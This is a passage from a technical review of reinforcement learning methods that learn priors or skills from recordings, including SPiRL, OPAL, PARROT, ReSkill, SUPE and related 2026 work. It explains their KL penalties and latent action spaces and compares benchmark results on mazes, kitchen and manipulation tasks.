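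### When the average is a bad action

The mixture formula assumes that the default can represent any distribution. When actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a joint, many defaults can produce only a Gaussian, a bell curve with a single peak. Tirumala and colleagues give an example in which an agent must go left (−1) or right (+1) depending on whether a light is on. A default without information about the light should have a peak at each value, but a Gaussian has to cover both with a single peak at 0. Its most probable action is then 0, which is wrong whether the light is on or off.

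Suppose left and right are equally likely, and the agent's policy for each is a narrow Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best single Gaussian for the default has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. This default makes the useless middle action about 1.65 times as likely as either correct one. The agent's divergence from it is 2.31, whereas its divergence from the true two-peaked mixture would be ln 2, or 0.69. The extra 1.62 comes entirely from restricting the default to a single Gaussian, not from hiding the light.

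A latent variable solves this problem. The default first draws a vector z, and a decoder then turns z into a Gaussian over actions. If half the values of z decode into going left and the other half into going right, the resulting distribution has two peaks with almost no probability between them.

The divergence between two such distributions is hard to calculate directly, so Tirumala and colleagues use an upper bound:

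KL(actions) ≤ KL(choice of z) + average KL(actions given z)

If the policy and the default share a decoder, the last term is zero and the agent pays only for its choice of z.

One test of the effect used a task in which the ant had to push a box to a target. For a fixed state of the ant and the box, the distribution of the policy's actions across goals had several peaks. The policy's average divergence was 11.35 from a single-peaked default and 2.64 from a default with a latent variable. Some of this gap may be due to the shared decoder, which also limits what the policy can do.

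That limit can hurt performance. When the ant had to run down a corridor and jump over gaps of varying width, a decoder that had learned only to walk handled the small gaps but did badly on the large ones. An agent with its own decoder learned to jump gaps of every width.

A default that fits the mixture loosely can be more useful than one that fits it closely. Tirumala and colleagues also trained defaults on four simple tasks that each rewarded the agent for choosing points in a particular part of a plane. A default made of several Gaussians matched the four solutions almost perfectly, while a single round Gaussian spread over the whole area. On a fifth task, whose best point lay away from the others, the agent with the broad default adapted better in ten rounds of training. A broad default puts probability on bad actions, but it can also cover solutions that no earlier task needed.

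### Hidden information in recent systems

Robotics researchers still hide goals from learned defaults, although the defaults now often come from imitation. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* starts with a controller that learned to reproduce the recorded movements of real rats. The paper distils this controller into an encoder, which maps the rat's body state and the next target poses to z, and a decoder, which turns z into joint movements. It then uses two defaults over z, both of which receive only the body state.

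The motion prior trains together with the encoder, so training can reduce the divergence between them either by fitting the prior to the encoder better or by making the encoder use less information about the goal. The behaviour prior trains afterwards, with the encoder frozen, so it can only move closer to the mixture. The encoder's average divergence was 14.35 from the motion prior and 5.88 from the behaviour prior. Random sampling from the behaviour prior also produced more varied movements, whereas the motion prior tended to continue whatever the rat was already doing.

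The behaviour prior fit more closely than the motion prior, but it was less stable when a task policy tried to steer the rat by correcting the prior's output. SCAMPER therefore uses both priors. At each moment, its task policy selects whether to explore by sampling from the behaviour prior or pursue the goal by correcting the motion prior's output. The system learned tasks with sparse reward while keeping the rat's movements natural.

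*CoorDex* (Li, Li et al., 2026) applied a similar design to a simulated humanoid robot with a five-fingered hand. One prior covers the body and another the hand, and each receives only the state of its own joints. The average output of each prior serves as the default command, and a policy trained on the task adds corrections. The robot succeeded in 55% of attempts at picking up a bottle while walking, 66% at opening a fridge while stepping back, and 89% at picking up a cube and turning around. On the bottle task, training failed when the policy controlled every joint directly, and also when a single network produced the corrections for both body and hand. These comparisons show that the priors and the structure of the corrections matter, but they do not isolate the effect of hiding the goal from the priors.

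In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) apply the same asymmetry to language models. They train a "teacher" that receives hints, such as the list of tools that a stronger model used to solve the problem, and a "student" that does not. The teacher maximises reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the student, and the student learns to match the teacher. Galashov and Tirumala used the same loop, with the default policy in the student's role. The purpose here is different, because the student is the model that will be used after training, when no hints are available.

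This makes the averaging failure more serious, because nothing corrects the student's output afterwards. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, describes a related finding from robotics. When a teacher acts on information its student lacks, imitation averages that information out, and the student's policy can be provably poor.

The penalty on the teacher reduces this risk by favouring successful solutions that the student could already plausibly produce. With the Qwen3-8B model, the method had success rates of 41% to 44% on a travel-planning benchmark, depending on the version, compared with 27.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The usual approach of imitating the stronger model's full reasoning and then applying reinforcement learning reached 32%.

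Penaloza and colleagues also observed a collapse in the opposite direction from the one in Distral. In one set of runs, they trained only the teacher, with hints that named the tools but didn't explain how to use them. The teacher learned to ignore the hints, so the divergence fell almost to zero early in training, and the teacher performed worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. This happened even with the penalty weight at zero, so the penalty cannot be the whole cause. It may also matter that the teacher and student are a single network with different inputs, so training one changes the other. Training the teacher and student together was the most reliable of the versions they tried.

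## SPiRL: learning skills and a prior over them from recordings

SPiRL learns its default from recordings, before any training with reward. Its skill prior receives only the current state, and the recordings have no goal labels, so the prior has to average over whatever the recorded agents were trying to do. Galashov and Tirumala obtained a similar average by leaving the goal out of the default's input, but they averaged over the agent's own policies rather than the behaviour of other people and programs.

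### Turning recordings into skills

The recordings can come from human operators, scripted controllers or trained agents. They don't need to include rewards, labels for where one movement ends and the next begins, or a complete solution to the new task. SPiRL picks random stretches of H consecutive actions and treats each stretch as a skill. Because H is fixed, the method doesn't need to search for natural boundaries, but a stretch may start halfway through a movement such as a lift.

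Three networks train together on these stretches:

1. The encoder reads the H actions and outputs a Gaussian distribution over z, a vector of ten numbers.
2. The decoder receives a sample of z and tries to reproduce the H actions.
3. The skill prior receives only the state at the start of the stretch and outputs its own Gaussian over z.

The networks are small, and Pertsch and colleagues trained them in about eight hours on one graphics processor. For a single stretch, training minimises

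L = Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² + β KL(q(z | a) ‖ N(0, I)) + KL(q̄(z | a) ‖ p(z | s₁))

where aᵢ is a recorded action, âᵢ is the decoder's version of it, q is the encoder's distribution and p is the skill prior's. The squared error makes the decoded movement match the recording. The term with β is the variational autoencoder's usual pull towards a standard bell curve, N(0, I). Its weight is small, 0.01 for the maze and block-stacking tests described below and 0.0005 for the kitchen test.

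In the last term, the skill prior learns to predict the encoder's output from the starting state s₁. The bar over q means that this term updates only the prior. Otherwise the encoder could lower the loss by giving different skills similar vectors, which are easier to predict. SCAMPER trains its motion prior and encoder together, so its encoder can lower the loss this way.

### Why the prior covers every recorded skill

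Recordings often show several skills starting from the same state. How the prior handles them depends on the order of the two distributions in the last term. KL(q ‖ p) is an average over the vectors that the encoder produces, so the loss becomes very large if the prior gives almost no probability to a recorded skill. Giving some probability to vectors that match no recorded skill raises the loss much less.

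Suppose z has one dimension and the gripper is on the kettle. Half the recordings continue with a lift, which the encoder places near +1, and half with a tilt, which it places near −1. If these peaks are as narrow as those in the earlier left-or-right example, the broad Gaussian centred on 0 again has an average loss of 2.31. A narrow prior that matches the lifts exactly has a loss of 0 on the lifts and 200 on the tilts, or 100 on average. Training therefore produces the broad prior, which covers both lifts and tilts.

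Reversing the order of the divergence could favour the narrow prior. If training measured the divergence from the prior to the combined distribution of lifts and tilts, the narrow prior would score 0.69 and the broad one about 18, so the learned prior could leave out tilting entirely.

As in that example, the broad Gaussian also gives high probability to the useless options in the middle. Pertsch and colleagues tried priors with several peaks, but a single Gaussian worked equally well in their tests.

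### Learning a new task

When the agent starts on a new task, the decoder and the skill prior stay fixed, and a high-level policy learns to choose skills. It starts as a copy of the skill prior. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The policy picks a vector z based on the current state.
2. The decoder turns z into H actions, and the agent carries them all out.
3. The agent stores the starting state, z, the total reward over the H steps and the state it reached.
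4. A value network learns to predict Q(s, z), the reward to come minus the later penalties.
5. The policy changes so as to increase Q(s, z) − α KL(π(z | s) ‖ p(z | s)).
6. The penalty weight α rises or falls, as explained below.

SPiRL modifies soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that normally adds an entropy bonus, which amounts to using a uniform default. SPiRL replaces this bonus with a penalty for diverging from the skill prior, applied once per skill. Because the decoder does not receive the state, the arm finishes the planned movement even if the kettle slips.

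The policy is the first argument of this divergence, so the divergence penalises it for choosing skills that the prior makes unlikely but lets it drop skills that the prior covers. In the example above, a policy that always lifts has a divergence of 2.31 from the broad prior, so a broad prior lets the policy specialise with a moderate penalty.

### The target divergence

A suitable value for α depends on the size of the rewards. If a designer doubles every reward, α must also double to keep the same best policy. SPiRL avoids this by asking the designer for a target divergence, δ, and adjusting α during training:

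α ← α + η (KL(π ‖ p) − δ)

Here η is a small step size, and α never goes below zero. α rises when the policy's divergence from the prior exceeds δ, which pulls the policy back toward the prior, and falls when the divergence is below δ, which gives reward more influence. The divergence therefore tends to settle near δ, even when a smaller one would be enough. Because the rule uses one α for all states, it controls the average divergence, which can be higher in some states than in others.

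Pertsch and colleagues tuned δ separately for each environment, setting it to 1 for maze navigation and 5 for both manipulation tasks. If a policy keeps only a fraction m of the prior's probability, without changing the relative probabilities of the skills it keeps, its divergence from the prior is −ln m. A divergence of 1 corresponds to keeping about 37% of the prior's probability, and a divergence of 5 to keeping about 0.7%, so the manipulation policies could be far more selective than the maze policy.

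### Three tests

All three tests were simulations with sparse rewards, and Pertsch and colleagues ran each method with three random seeds.

| Test | Recordings | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 85,000 trajectories through small random mazes | Reach one goal in a maze four times as large |
| Block stacking | 37,000 sequences by a noisy scripted controller with 5 blocks | Stack as many of 11 blocks as possible |
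| Kitchen | 400 sequences by people steering a robot arm | Complete four subtasks in a sequence absent from the recordings |

The experiments compared SPiRL with four other agents. The first learned from scratch, and the second started from behavioural cloning and continued with reinforcement learning. The third had a prior over single actions instead of skills. The fourth chose among the same learned skills as SPiRL but had no skill prior.

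In the maze, only SPiRL reached the goal. To see why, the researchers let the agent move for a million steps by sampling skills from the prior, without any learning. It went through doorways and along corridors, and covered much of the maze. An agent that chose skills at random often hit walls, and one that sampled single actions from a prior also explored much less.

SPiRL stacked 3.5 blocks on average, compared with 1.5 for the best alternative. In example kitchen runs, it opened the microwave, moved the kettle, turned on a burner and switched on the light. The agent with a single-action prior completed two of these subtasks, and the agent with skills but no prior completed one. In both manipulation tests, the single-action prior did about as well as behavioural cloning. Skills without the prior did no better than learning from scratch, so the gains came from combining skills with the prior.

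These tests mainly measure how well an agent recombines familiar movements, because the small mazes had the same kinds of doorways as the large one and the kitchen recordings contained every subtask the agent later needed. With only three seeds, the exact size of each gain is uncertain, but the maze result is hard to attribute to chance because none of the four alternatives reached the goal.

Pertsch and colleagues also trained three agents with different goals using the same maze prior. By the end of training, all three reached their goals in nearly every attempt. The prior favoured going through doorways over hitting walls, which is usually more useful wherever the goal is.

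### Which parts of the method matter

The skill prior helps SPiRL in two ways, as the policy's starting point and as the reference for the penalty. Pertsch and colleagues removed each use separately.

When the agent started from the prior but trained without the penalty for departing from it, it failed to learn the task well. It quickly moved away from the prior because it was trained with ordinary SAC, whose entropy bonus favours a uniform policy. The experiment therefore compares a learned default with a uniform one. It does not test what would happen with neither a penalty nor a bonus.

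With the penalty kept but the policy started from random weights, the agent still learned the tasks, though more slowly and less stably. It also needed help exploring, so for the first 500,000 steps it sampled every skill directly from the prior, and its own policy gradually took over during the next 500,000. Without this help, training could get stuck with a policy that matched the prior in a small region and never left that region.

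In the block-stacking test, the researchers also varied the length of the skills and the size of the vector z. Very short skills gave too little benefit over single actions. Very long skills slowed learning because they can contain more different behaviours, which gives the agent more to search. The vector had to be large enough to represent the variety of skills, but enlarging it further made little difference. Pertsch and colleagues attribute this to the prior, which keeps the search in the relevant part of the space however many dimensions it has.

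Giving the decoder the state at the start of each skill did not help, and sometimes made learning worse. The researchers suggest that the same z then produces different movements in different states, which makes the effects of choosing a given z harder to learn. Later methods, however, use decoders that receive the current state at every step, so that a skill can respond to what happens while it runs. *Residual Skill Policies* (Rana, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 follow-up by members of the SPiRL team in which such a decoder significantly improved results. The results may differ because of how often the decoder receives the state.

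### What poor recordings do to the prior

SPiRL's loss weights every recorded stretch equally, so the prior learns how common a skill is rather than how useful it is. Pertsch and colleagues tested the effect of this by mixing random actions into the block-stacking recordings. The agent stacked 3.5 blocks on average with no random data, 2.0 with 50% random data and 1.0 with 75%. The best alternative stacked 1.5 blocks with clean recordings, so SPiRL still did better than that when half its data was random, but not when three quarters was.

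Recordings of clumsy but purposeful behaviour did less harm. In the maze, the researchers replaced the expert trajectories with those of a cloned policy that hit walls 2.5 times per trajectory on average. With the prior learned from these, the agent explored less widely but still reached a distant goal in every attempt after fewer than a million steps. An agent without the prior had not reached it after three million.

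*Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (Zhang and Guo, 2024) introduces SeRLA, an extension of SPiRL designed to make use of poor data. SeRLA supplements the expert recordings with ten times as many easily collected trajectories from an agent with very little training. It still fits the decoder and the skill prior to expert recordings only. The extra data affects the encoder through a classifier trained to recognise expert skills. The classifier treats skills from the extra data as unlabelled, since some may be useful, and the encoder is trained to make the two groups hard to tell apart. SeRLA also adds slight noise to the skill vectors during training to make the skills more robust.

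Across five seeds, SeRLA outperformed SPiRL on a maze, two kitchen tasks and another simulated robot benchmark. In one kitchen task, the agent had to complete subtasks in an order that did not match the recordings. SeRLA without the added noise also beat SPiRL on all four, so the noise alone does not explain the gain.

### Skills that adapt during learning

SPiRL's decoder stays fixed on the new task, so the agent can rearrange its skills but cannot improve them. Rana and colleagues designed tasks where this limitation matters. Their recordings came from simple controllers that pushed and grasped a block on an empty table. In the new tasks, a simulated arm had to push a block on a slippery table, put one into a tray with raised edges, stack one on a larger block, or use a hook to move unfamiliar objects over bumps. Stacking required raising the gripper higher than the recorded controllers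 could.

Their method, ReSkill, adds a second policy that corrects each action from the decoder:

action = decoded action + correction

This policy receives the state, the chosen skill and the decoded action, and learns from the reward at every step. At first its corrections are random and would spoil useful skills, so ReSkill multiplies them by a weight that rises from about 0.05 to 0.95 over the first 20,000 steps.

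ReSkill also replaces SPiRL's single Gaussian prior with a normalising flow, a network that can represent a distribution with many peaks. The agent chooses skills through this network with no penalty on its choice, an approach that comes from PARROT.

Rana and colleagues found that ReSkill learned fastest and performed best on all four tasks, with five seeds each. SPiRL learned faster than the methods without skills on the tray and hook tasks, but its final performance stayed lower. The corrections mainly improved ReSkill's final performance, which fell without them. The skill prior mainly helped the agent get started, and without it ReSkill learned the harder tasks more slowly and failed at stacking.

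The researchers also measured the percentage of the first 20,000 steps in which each exploration method moved an object. It was 45.4% for skills chosen through the prior, 9.39% for random skills, 4.72% for a prior over single actions and 0.56% for random actions.

ReSkill without corrections still learned faster than SPiRL. Rana and colleagues argue that the penalty takes time to bring SPiRL's policy close to the prior. This explanation does not fit the original SPiRL well, because its policy starts as a copy of the prior. The extra peaks in ReSkill's prior, its decoder's access to the state or the different learning algorithm could also account for the gap. ReSkill's agent can in theory choose any skill, but it is very unlikely to try one that the recordings do not contain.

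### Using the recordings a second time

SPiRL discards the recordings once it has learned the skills. *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration* (Wilcoxson, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that this wastes information, because recordings also show which skills follow one another and where they lead. Its method, SUPE, learns skills and a state-dependent prior much as SPiRL does, then keeps the recordings as training data for the high-level policy.

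To learn from a recorded stretch, the high-level policy needs to know which skill it shows and how much reward it earned. The encoder supplies the skill, ẑ. The recordings have no rewards, so SUPE makes an optimistic guess:

r̂ = predicted reward + c × novelty

A network trained on the agent's own experience predicts the reward. To measure novelty, SUPE trains another network to match the outputs of a fixed random network on the states and skills the agent has tried. The mismatch is large for unfamiliar combinations, and the constant c sets how much weight it gets. A recorded route into an unexplored corridor therefore looks promising, and the policy learns to go there before the agent has visited it. Each update draws half its examples from the recordings and half from the agent's new experience.

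Wilcoxson and colleagues tested SUPE on 42 tasks with sparse rewards. In three mazes with a simulated ant, SUPE first reached the goal after about 25,000 steps on average. An agent that used the same skills but discarded the recordings needed about 80,000, and one that reused the recordings without learning skills needed about 46,000. In the larger mazes with a simulated humanoid, only SUPE earned any reward.

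SUPE has no penalty for diverging from the skill prior and uses an entropy bonus instead. When Wilcoxson and colleagues added SPiRL's penalty to SUPE, the agent learned no faster at the start in the ant mazes and finished with a lower success rate. Varying the target divergence from 5 to 50 had little effect. In the kitchen environment, the penalty made training unstable because the prior was extremely narrow in some states.

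In SPiRL's own ablation, by contrast, replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus hurt performance. SUPE's reuse of recordings probably explains much of the difference. Its policy trains on sequences of sensible skills from the recordings throughout, so it has another source for the information that SPiRL's policy gets from the prior. SUPE also adds a novelty bonus to the agent's new experience. The penalty is therefore one way to bring recorded behaviour into learning, and how much it helps depends on what else the agent has to learn from.

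Poor recordings limit SUPE too. When the data came from an ant moving in random directions with a lot of noise, every skill-based method failed completely. With clean expert data, a method without skills did slightly better than SUPE, perhaps because the agent then had little exploring to do. SUPE still reached the same final success rate with only 5% of the original trajectories, so the quality of the movements seems to have mattered more than their number.

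SUPE's high-level policy also has to learn from scratch which skills to choose. *SPAARS* (2026) instead starts from a policy pretrained with OPAL and reports that this removes the slow initial period.

### How SPiRL compares with methods from 2026

*Learning Options for Compositional Motor Control with Adapter Banks* (Kumar, Mattar and Duncker, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison with SPiRL. Its method, CABRA, replaces the continuous vector z with a choice among ten learned modules that each change a shared network's activity in a different way. In the kitchen test, CABRA keeps the rest of SPiRL's approach: a fixed low-level network, a new skill every ten steps, and a penalty for deviating from a prior learned from recordings.

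CABRA began to earn reward earlier than SPiRL, but the two methods performed about equally by the end. Over the last 200 of 5,000 attempts, CABRA completed an average of 2.74 of the four subtasks and SPiRL completed 2.76. Neither consistently completed all four during those attempts. Kumar and colleagues ran each method only once, so CABRA's faster start could be luck.

Other recent work has improved more on SPiRL by changing which recorded behaviour the agent learns. *Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Anakewat, Osa and Harada, 2026) criticises SPiRL, OPAL and SUPE for copying good and bad stretches of behaviour alike. Its method, QDOS, estimates each stretch's advantage A, which is how much better the stretch turns out than is typical from the same state. It then weights the stretch in proportion to exp(A/λ), where a smaller λ favours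 good stretches more strongly. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the default by a factor of the same form. QDOS in effect applies some of that reward-based adjustment before the agent starts the new task, so its recordings need reward labels.

QDOS also encourages skills to differ from one another, and Anakewat and colleagues varied the weight given to this. With the better setting for each task, QDOS scored 80 out of 100 on a task in which a simulated ant moves a ball to a goal, while SUPE scored 27. On the kitchen recordings that SPiRL used, QDOS scored 100 and SUPE scored 85, but QDOS scored only 83 with its other setting. These results come from three seeds and often vary widely. The extra emphasis on variety did not help on recordings of high-quality block handling.

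Better weighting cannot add behaviour that the recordings lack. *APC-RL* (2026) tests agents with priors learned from other kitchen tasks. Every method failed to open a hinged cabinet unless it had a prior suited to that task.

In *Expert Behavior Prior Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent learns a prior over single actions from its own stored experience instead of from recordings made in advance. An extra term in the loss favours actions with high estimated Q. The agent then samples several actions from this prior and uses the one with the highest Q to guide the policy. The prior can improve as the agent does, but it gives no help at the start, when SPiRL's prior helps most.

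## OPAL and PARROT: building the prior into the action space

When a method penalises an agent for leaving the default policy, a large enough reward can always outweigh the penalty. If, in the robot arm's kettle task, sweeping gives 10 more reward than lifting, the best policy at α = 1 sweeps more than 99.9% of the time, even though the default sweeps only 10% of the time.

A prior can also limit what the agent is able to do. Suppose the arm acts through a decoder that learned only lifts and tilts, so that every vector z turns into one or the other. The arm then can't sweep, however large the reward for sweeping. But it can lift or tilt without penalty, even if tilts were rare in the recordings.

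SPiRL uses both devices: its agent is penalized for choosing unlikely skills, and its fixed decoder can only produce movements like the recorded ones. OPAL and PARROT, also from 2020, rely mainly on changing the agent's action space. OPAL replaces it with a smaller space made of recorded kinds of behaviour. PARROT keeps every action available but rearranges the space so likely actions are easy to find.

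### How OPAL learns its skills

In *OPAL*, Ajay, Kumar and colleagues (2020) set out to improve offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a task from recordings without trying anything itself. The main danger is that the agent overestimates the value of an action missing from the recordings. It cannot try the action, so it never discovers the mistake. OPAL reduces this danger by having the agent choose among skills learned from the recordings.

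Like SPiRL, OPAL trains an encoder, a decoder and a skill prior together on ten-step stretches of recorded behaviour. The encoder takes both states and actions and encodes them as z, a vector of eight numbers. The decoder receives the current state at every step and outputs a Gaussian over the next action, so it can correct the movement if a simulated robot stumbles partway through a skill. The skill prior, or predictor, again receives only the first state.

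Let τ stand for the recorded stretch, q for the encoder's distribution and ρ for the predictor's. Training minimises the average of

−Σ ln π(aₜ | sₜ, z)

subject to the condition that, on average,

KL(q(z | τ) ‖ ρ(z | s₀)) ≤ ε

The first expression is the reconstruction loss, which is low when the decoder gives the recorded actions a high probability. The condition keeps z roughly predictable from the first state s₀, which stops the encoder from storing every accidental detail of a stretch. Ajay and colleagues add the divergence to the loss with a weight of 0.1 instead of enforcing a strict limit. In OPAL this term also trains the encoder, whereas SPiRL uses it to train only the prior.

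The condition has to be weak enough to let the encoder give different stretches different vectors. If a single policy could have produced all the recordings, the decoder could reproduce the actions from the state alone. Under a strong condition, the encoder might then give every stretch the same distribution over z, leaving the high-level policy with nothing to choose between.

### Turning recordings into decisions about skills

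To learn a task, OPAL needs recordings with reward labels, which can be the same recordings with rewards added. The encoder assigns a vector z to each stretch, and the ten steps become a single decision with four parts:

(first state, z, discounted reward over the stretch, state after the stretch)

If a simulated ant reaches its goal on the seventh step of a stretch and γ is 0.99, the reward for the stretch is 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94. Any offline algorithm can then learn a high-level policy from these decisions. Ajay and colleagues used conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for choices that the recordings do not support.

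OPAL also fine-tunes the decoder by behavioural cloning on the same stretches and their assigned vectors. This keeps the labels accurate, so when the high-level policy picks a z, the decoder produces the kind of movement that led to the recorded reward.

### What the restriction can cost

An agent that acts through learned skills may be unable to follow the best policy. Ajay and colleagues proved an upper bound on how much more reward the best policy overall can earn than the best policy that chooses among the skills.

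The bound on how much reward the agent can lose depends mainly on how common the best policy's behaviour is in the data. The measure of this is the difference between two distributions of ten-step stretches, one from the best policy and one from the policies that produced the recordings, starting in the same states. The difference ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap, and a smaller average difference gives a lower bound. The bound also rises with the decoder's reconstruction error, with the sampling error from having a limited number of recordings, and with how much more often the best policy visits some states than the recordings do.

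Longer skills reduce the bound's overall multiplier but are harder to reconstruct, so Ajay and colleagues chose the skill length by experiment.

The bound is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting the loss. With γ = 0.99 and ten-step skills, it is below the largest possible loss only if the average difference and the error terms add up to less than about 0.1. It also applies to the best policy the skills allow, which offline learning may not find. A second bound covers the policy that CQL learns and suggests that making fewer decisions in a smaller space reduces errors caused by limited data.

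### OPAL's results

The main tests used D4RL, a public collection of datasets. In its ant mazes, the recordings show a simulated ant walking between various places. The new task is to go from one corner to the opposite one, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. In the kitchen tasks, a simulated arm earns a reward for each object it puts into the right configuration. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over four random seeds.

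| Task | Behavioural cloning | CQL | CQL with OPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium ant maze | 0 | 53.7 | 81.1 |
| Large ant maze | 0 | 14.9 | 70.3 |
| Kitchen, mixed recordings | 47.5 | 52.4 | 69.3 |
| Kitchen, partly relevant recordings | 33.8 | 50.1 | 80.2 |

CQL trained on the same recordings with and without OPAL, so the gains come from how the agent used those recordings. The gains were clearest in the large maze. In the kitchen, EMaQ, a rival offline method, reached 70.8% and 74.6% without OPAL's skills.

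Ajay and colleagues then shortened the skills to one step. The agent still chose a vector z and acted through the decoder, but its success rate on the medium maze fell to 55.3%, about the same as CQL alone. The gain therefore depended on skills that last several steps. Restricting single actions to the kinds found in the dataset added almost nothing, perhaps because CQL already discourages actions outside it.

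The size of z mattered less. Success on the medium maze was 68.7% when z had four dimensions instead of eight, and 81.3% when it had sixteen.

Skills also helped when there was no reward. OPAL trained the high-level policy to copy the skills in ten successful demonstrations of each maze task. The agent succeeded in 81.5% of attempts on the medium maze and 63.5% on the large one. A policy trained to copy single actions, first from the undirected recordings and then from the demonstrations, succeeded in 30.1% and 9.2%.

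The results were mixed when the agent had to learn by trial and error. For these tests, Ajay and colleagues kept the decoder fixed and added a KL penalty for departing from the predictor, so this version of OPAL combines a restriction with a penalty. With sparse reward, it succeeded in 81.6% of attempts on the medium maze, where all three alternatives scored 0%, but it scored 0% on the large maze after 17.5 million steps.

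The skills were probably adequate for the large maze, since the same method reached 81.5% there when the reward depended on the distance to the goal and gave some guidance at every step. With sparse reward, the agent apparently did not find the goal often enough to learn from it.

Ajay and colleagues also tested a decoder that produced a whole sequence of actions without receiving the state. They trained it on a robot arm picking up and placing objects, then used the skills for other manipulation tasks. Average success rose from 15.2% to 70.1% on a set of ten tasks and from 5.1% to 45.3% on a set of fifty. Skills from one task can therefore help with many others if the tasks share basic movements such as grasping and placing.

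### The ant mazes in 2026

D4RL is still the default benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, according to *Minari* (2026), which describes a system for sharing such datasets. Scores have risen since OPAL, which succeeded 81.1% of the time on the medium maze and 70.3% on the large one. On the same two types of maze, the best success rates are 89.5% and 86.5% in *ReBRAC-v2* (2026), and 94.7% and 83.0% in *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The comparison with OPAL is loose because the newer scores use a version of the data labelled "v2", and Ajay and colleagues give no version.

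Several of the leading methods, including the one that scored 83.0%, choose single actions and learn no skills, so a high score on these mazes no longer requires the long skills that improved CQL's results in 2020.

High scores may also depend on which recordings are used. The software that generated D4RL is no longer maintained, so *Minari* includes new recordings of the same kinds of maze. On these, the best of six standard methods scored 56.7% on the medium maze and 26.7% on the large one.

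### How PARROT keeps every action reachable

OPAL's z has eight numbers, while ten steps of commands for an ant with eight motors have eighty. Most possible command sequences therefore have no z that would produce them. The decoder adds some random variation to each action, but the high-level policy can't control it.

Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *PARROT*, avoided this loss by working with one action at a time and giving z as many numbers as the action. Their prior is a network f that turns random noise and the current camera image into an action:

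a = f(z; s)

The network is a normalising flow, the type that ReSkill later used for its skill prior. In any given state it is *invertible*, so each action comes from exactly one z. An agent that chooses z can still produce any action.

The network gets this property from its layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, z₁ and z₂. It passes z₁ on unchanged and computes the rest of its output as

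y₂ = z₂ exp(v) + t

where two learned functions compute v and t from z₁ and the image. To reverse the layer, one computes v and t again from the unchanged part and solves for the other:

z₂ = (y₂ − t) exp(−v)

This always works because exp(v) is never zero. PARROT uses four such layers.

The network trains on recorded pairs of images and actions, without rewards. Training raises the probability density of the recorded actions, which is

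p(a | s) = p(z) |det(∂z/∂a)|

Here z is the noise that produces a, and p(z) is its density under a standard normal distribution. The last factor is large where the network maps a wide range of noise to a narrow range of actions. The trained network therefore maps most of the likely noise to actions that were common in the recordings.

Suppose that, in one state, people usually turned a joint by about 0.5, and the network learned the map a = 0.5 + 0.1z. Random noise then produces turns close to 0.5. A turn of 0 is still possible, but it requires z = −5, and random noise is that low or lower only about three times in ten million. If the agent learns that a turn of 0 earns more, its policy can choose values of z near −5 and make that turn every time.

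For a new task, the network stays fixed and the agent's policy over z begins as the same bell curve. The agent's actions therefore resemble the recorded ones before any learning, so a simulated arm reaches for the objects in front of it instead of moving aimlessly. The agent then trains with soft actor-critic, with no penalty for departing from the prior. Because every action has its own z, the best policy over z earns as much reward as the best policy over actions, whereas in OPAL the best policy over z may earn less.

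### PARROT's experiments

Singh and colleagues tested PARROT on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, such as lifting a vase or putting a can in a pan. The only input was a 48-by-48-pixel image, and the only reward was 1 for success. Each scene held three randomly placed objects, none of which appeared in the training data.

The data came from scripted controllers with random variation. The researchers kept only the attempts that ended with a successful grasp or with an object in a new place. This gave 50,000 trajectories of 25 steps each, or 1.25 million image-action pairs, involving more than 50 objects. The prior therefore learned from behaviour that was useful for some task, though not necessarily the new one.

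PARROT learned faster than the alternatives on most of the eight tasks, with three seeds for each method. An agent that learned from scratch made no progress on any task, and neither did one that used the recordings only to learn how to process images. An agent that started from behavioural cloning made progress on only two tasks. Singh and colleagues attribute its limited progress to the cloned policy's single-peaked distribution.

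The most informative comparison replaced the invertible network with a variational autoencoder that also worked one action at a time. This agent initially succeeded about as often as PARROT, but its performance levelled off much earlier, as one would expect if the autoencoder's action space lacked some of the actions the task needed. The comparison does not completely isolate invertibility, because one network's action space may also have been easier to learn in than the other's.

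Another variant used the prior only to collect experience, sampling 90% of its actions from the prior while a separate policy learned from the results. This worked on most tasks, but learning was slower and sometimes unstable. Singh and colleagues suspect that the policy had trouble learning from data that came mostly from another policy.

Priors trained on 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 trajectories performed similarly, and even 5,000 trajectories gave much better results than learning from scratch. The content of the data mattered more than the amount. A prior trained only on picking up and placing objects worked well for new grasping tasks, but one trained only on grasping had success rates close to zero on pick-and-place tasks.

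Placing an object requires opening the gripper, which never happened in the grasping data. The invertible network could still produce that action, but the agent was very unlikely to try it. Even with suitable data, PARROT needed thousands of attempts to reach high success rates.

PARROT also lacks OPAL's multi-step skills, so it makes a new choice at every step. This was manageable in tasks that took about 25 steps but might not be in a large maze.

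### Steering a pretrained robot policy through its noise

Many recent robot policies already turn noise into actions. For example, a *diffusion policy* refines random noise over several steps into an action or a short sequence of actions. Once trained on human demonstrations, it can produce different movements in the same state from different noise. If the refinement adds no further randomness, the state and the initial noise together determine the action, so the initial noise can serve the same purpose as PARROT's z.

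*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) builds on this similarity and cites PARROT as a forerunner. Its method, DSRL, leaves the pretrained policy unchanged and trains a small second policy to choose the first one's input noise. *OGPO* (2026) describes this as, in effect, a new decision problem in which the noise is the action and the pretrained policy is part of the environment. DSRL only needs to send noise to the pretrained policy and receive actions back, so it could work with a commercial model whose weights are secret.

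The full version of the method trains two estimates of value:

1. The agent chooses noise w, the pretrained policy turns it into an action, and the robot carries out the action.
2. One network learns from the resulting rewards to predict the value of each action.
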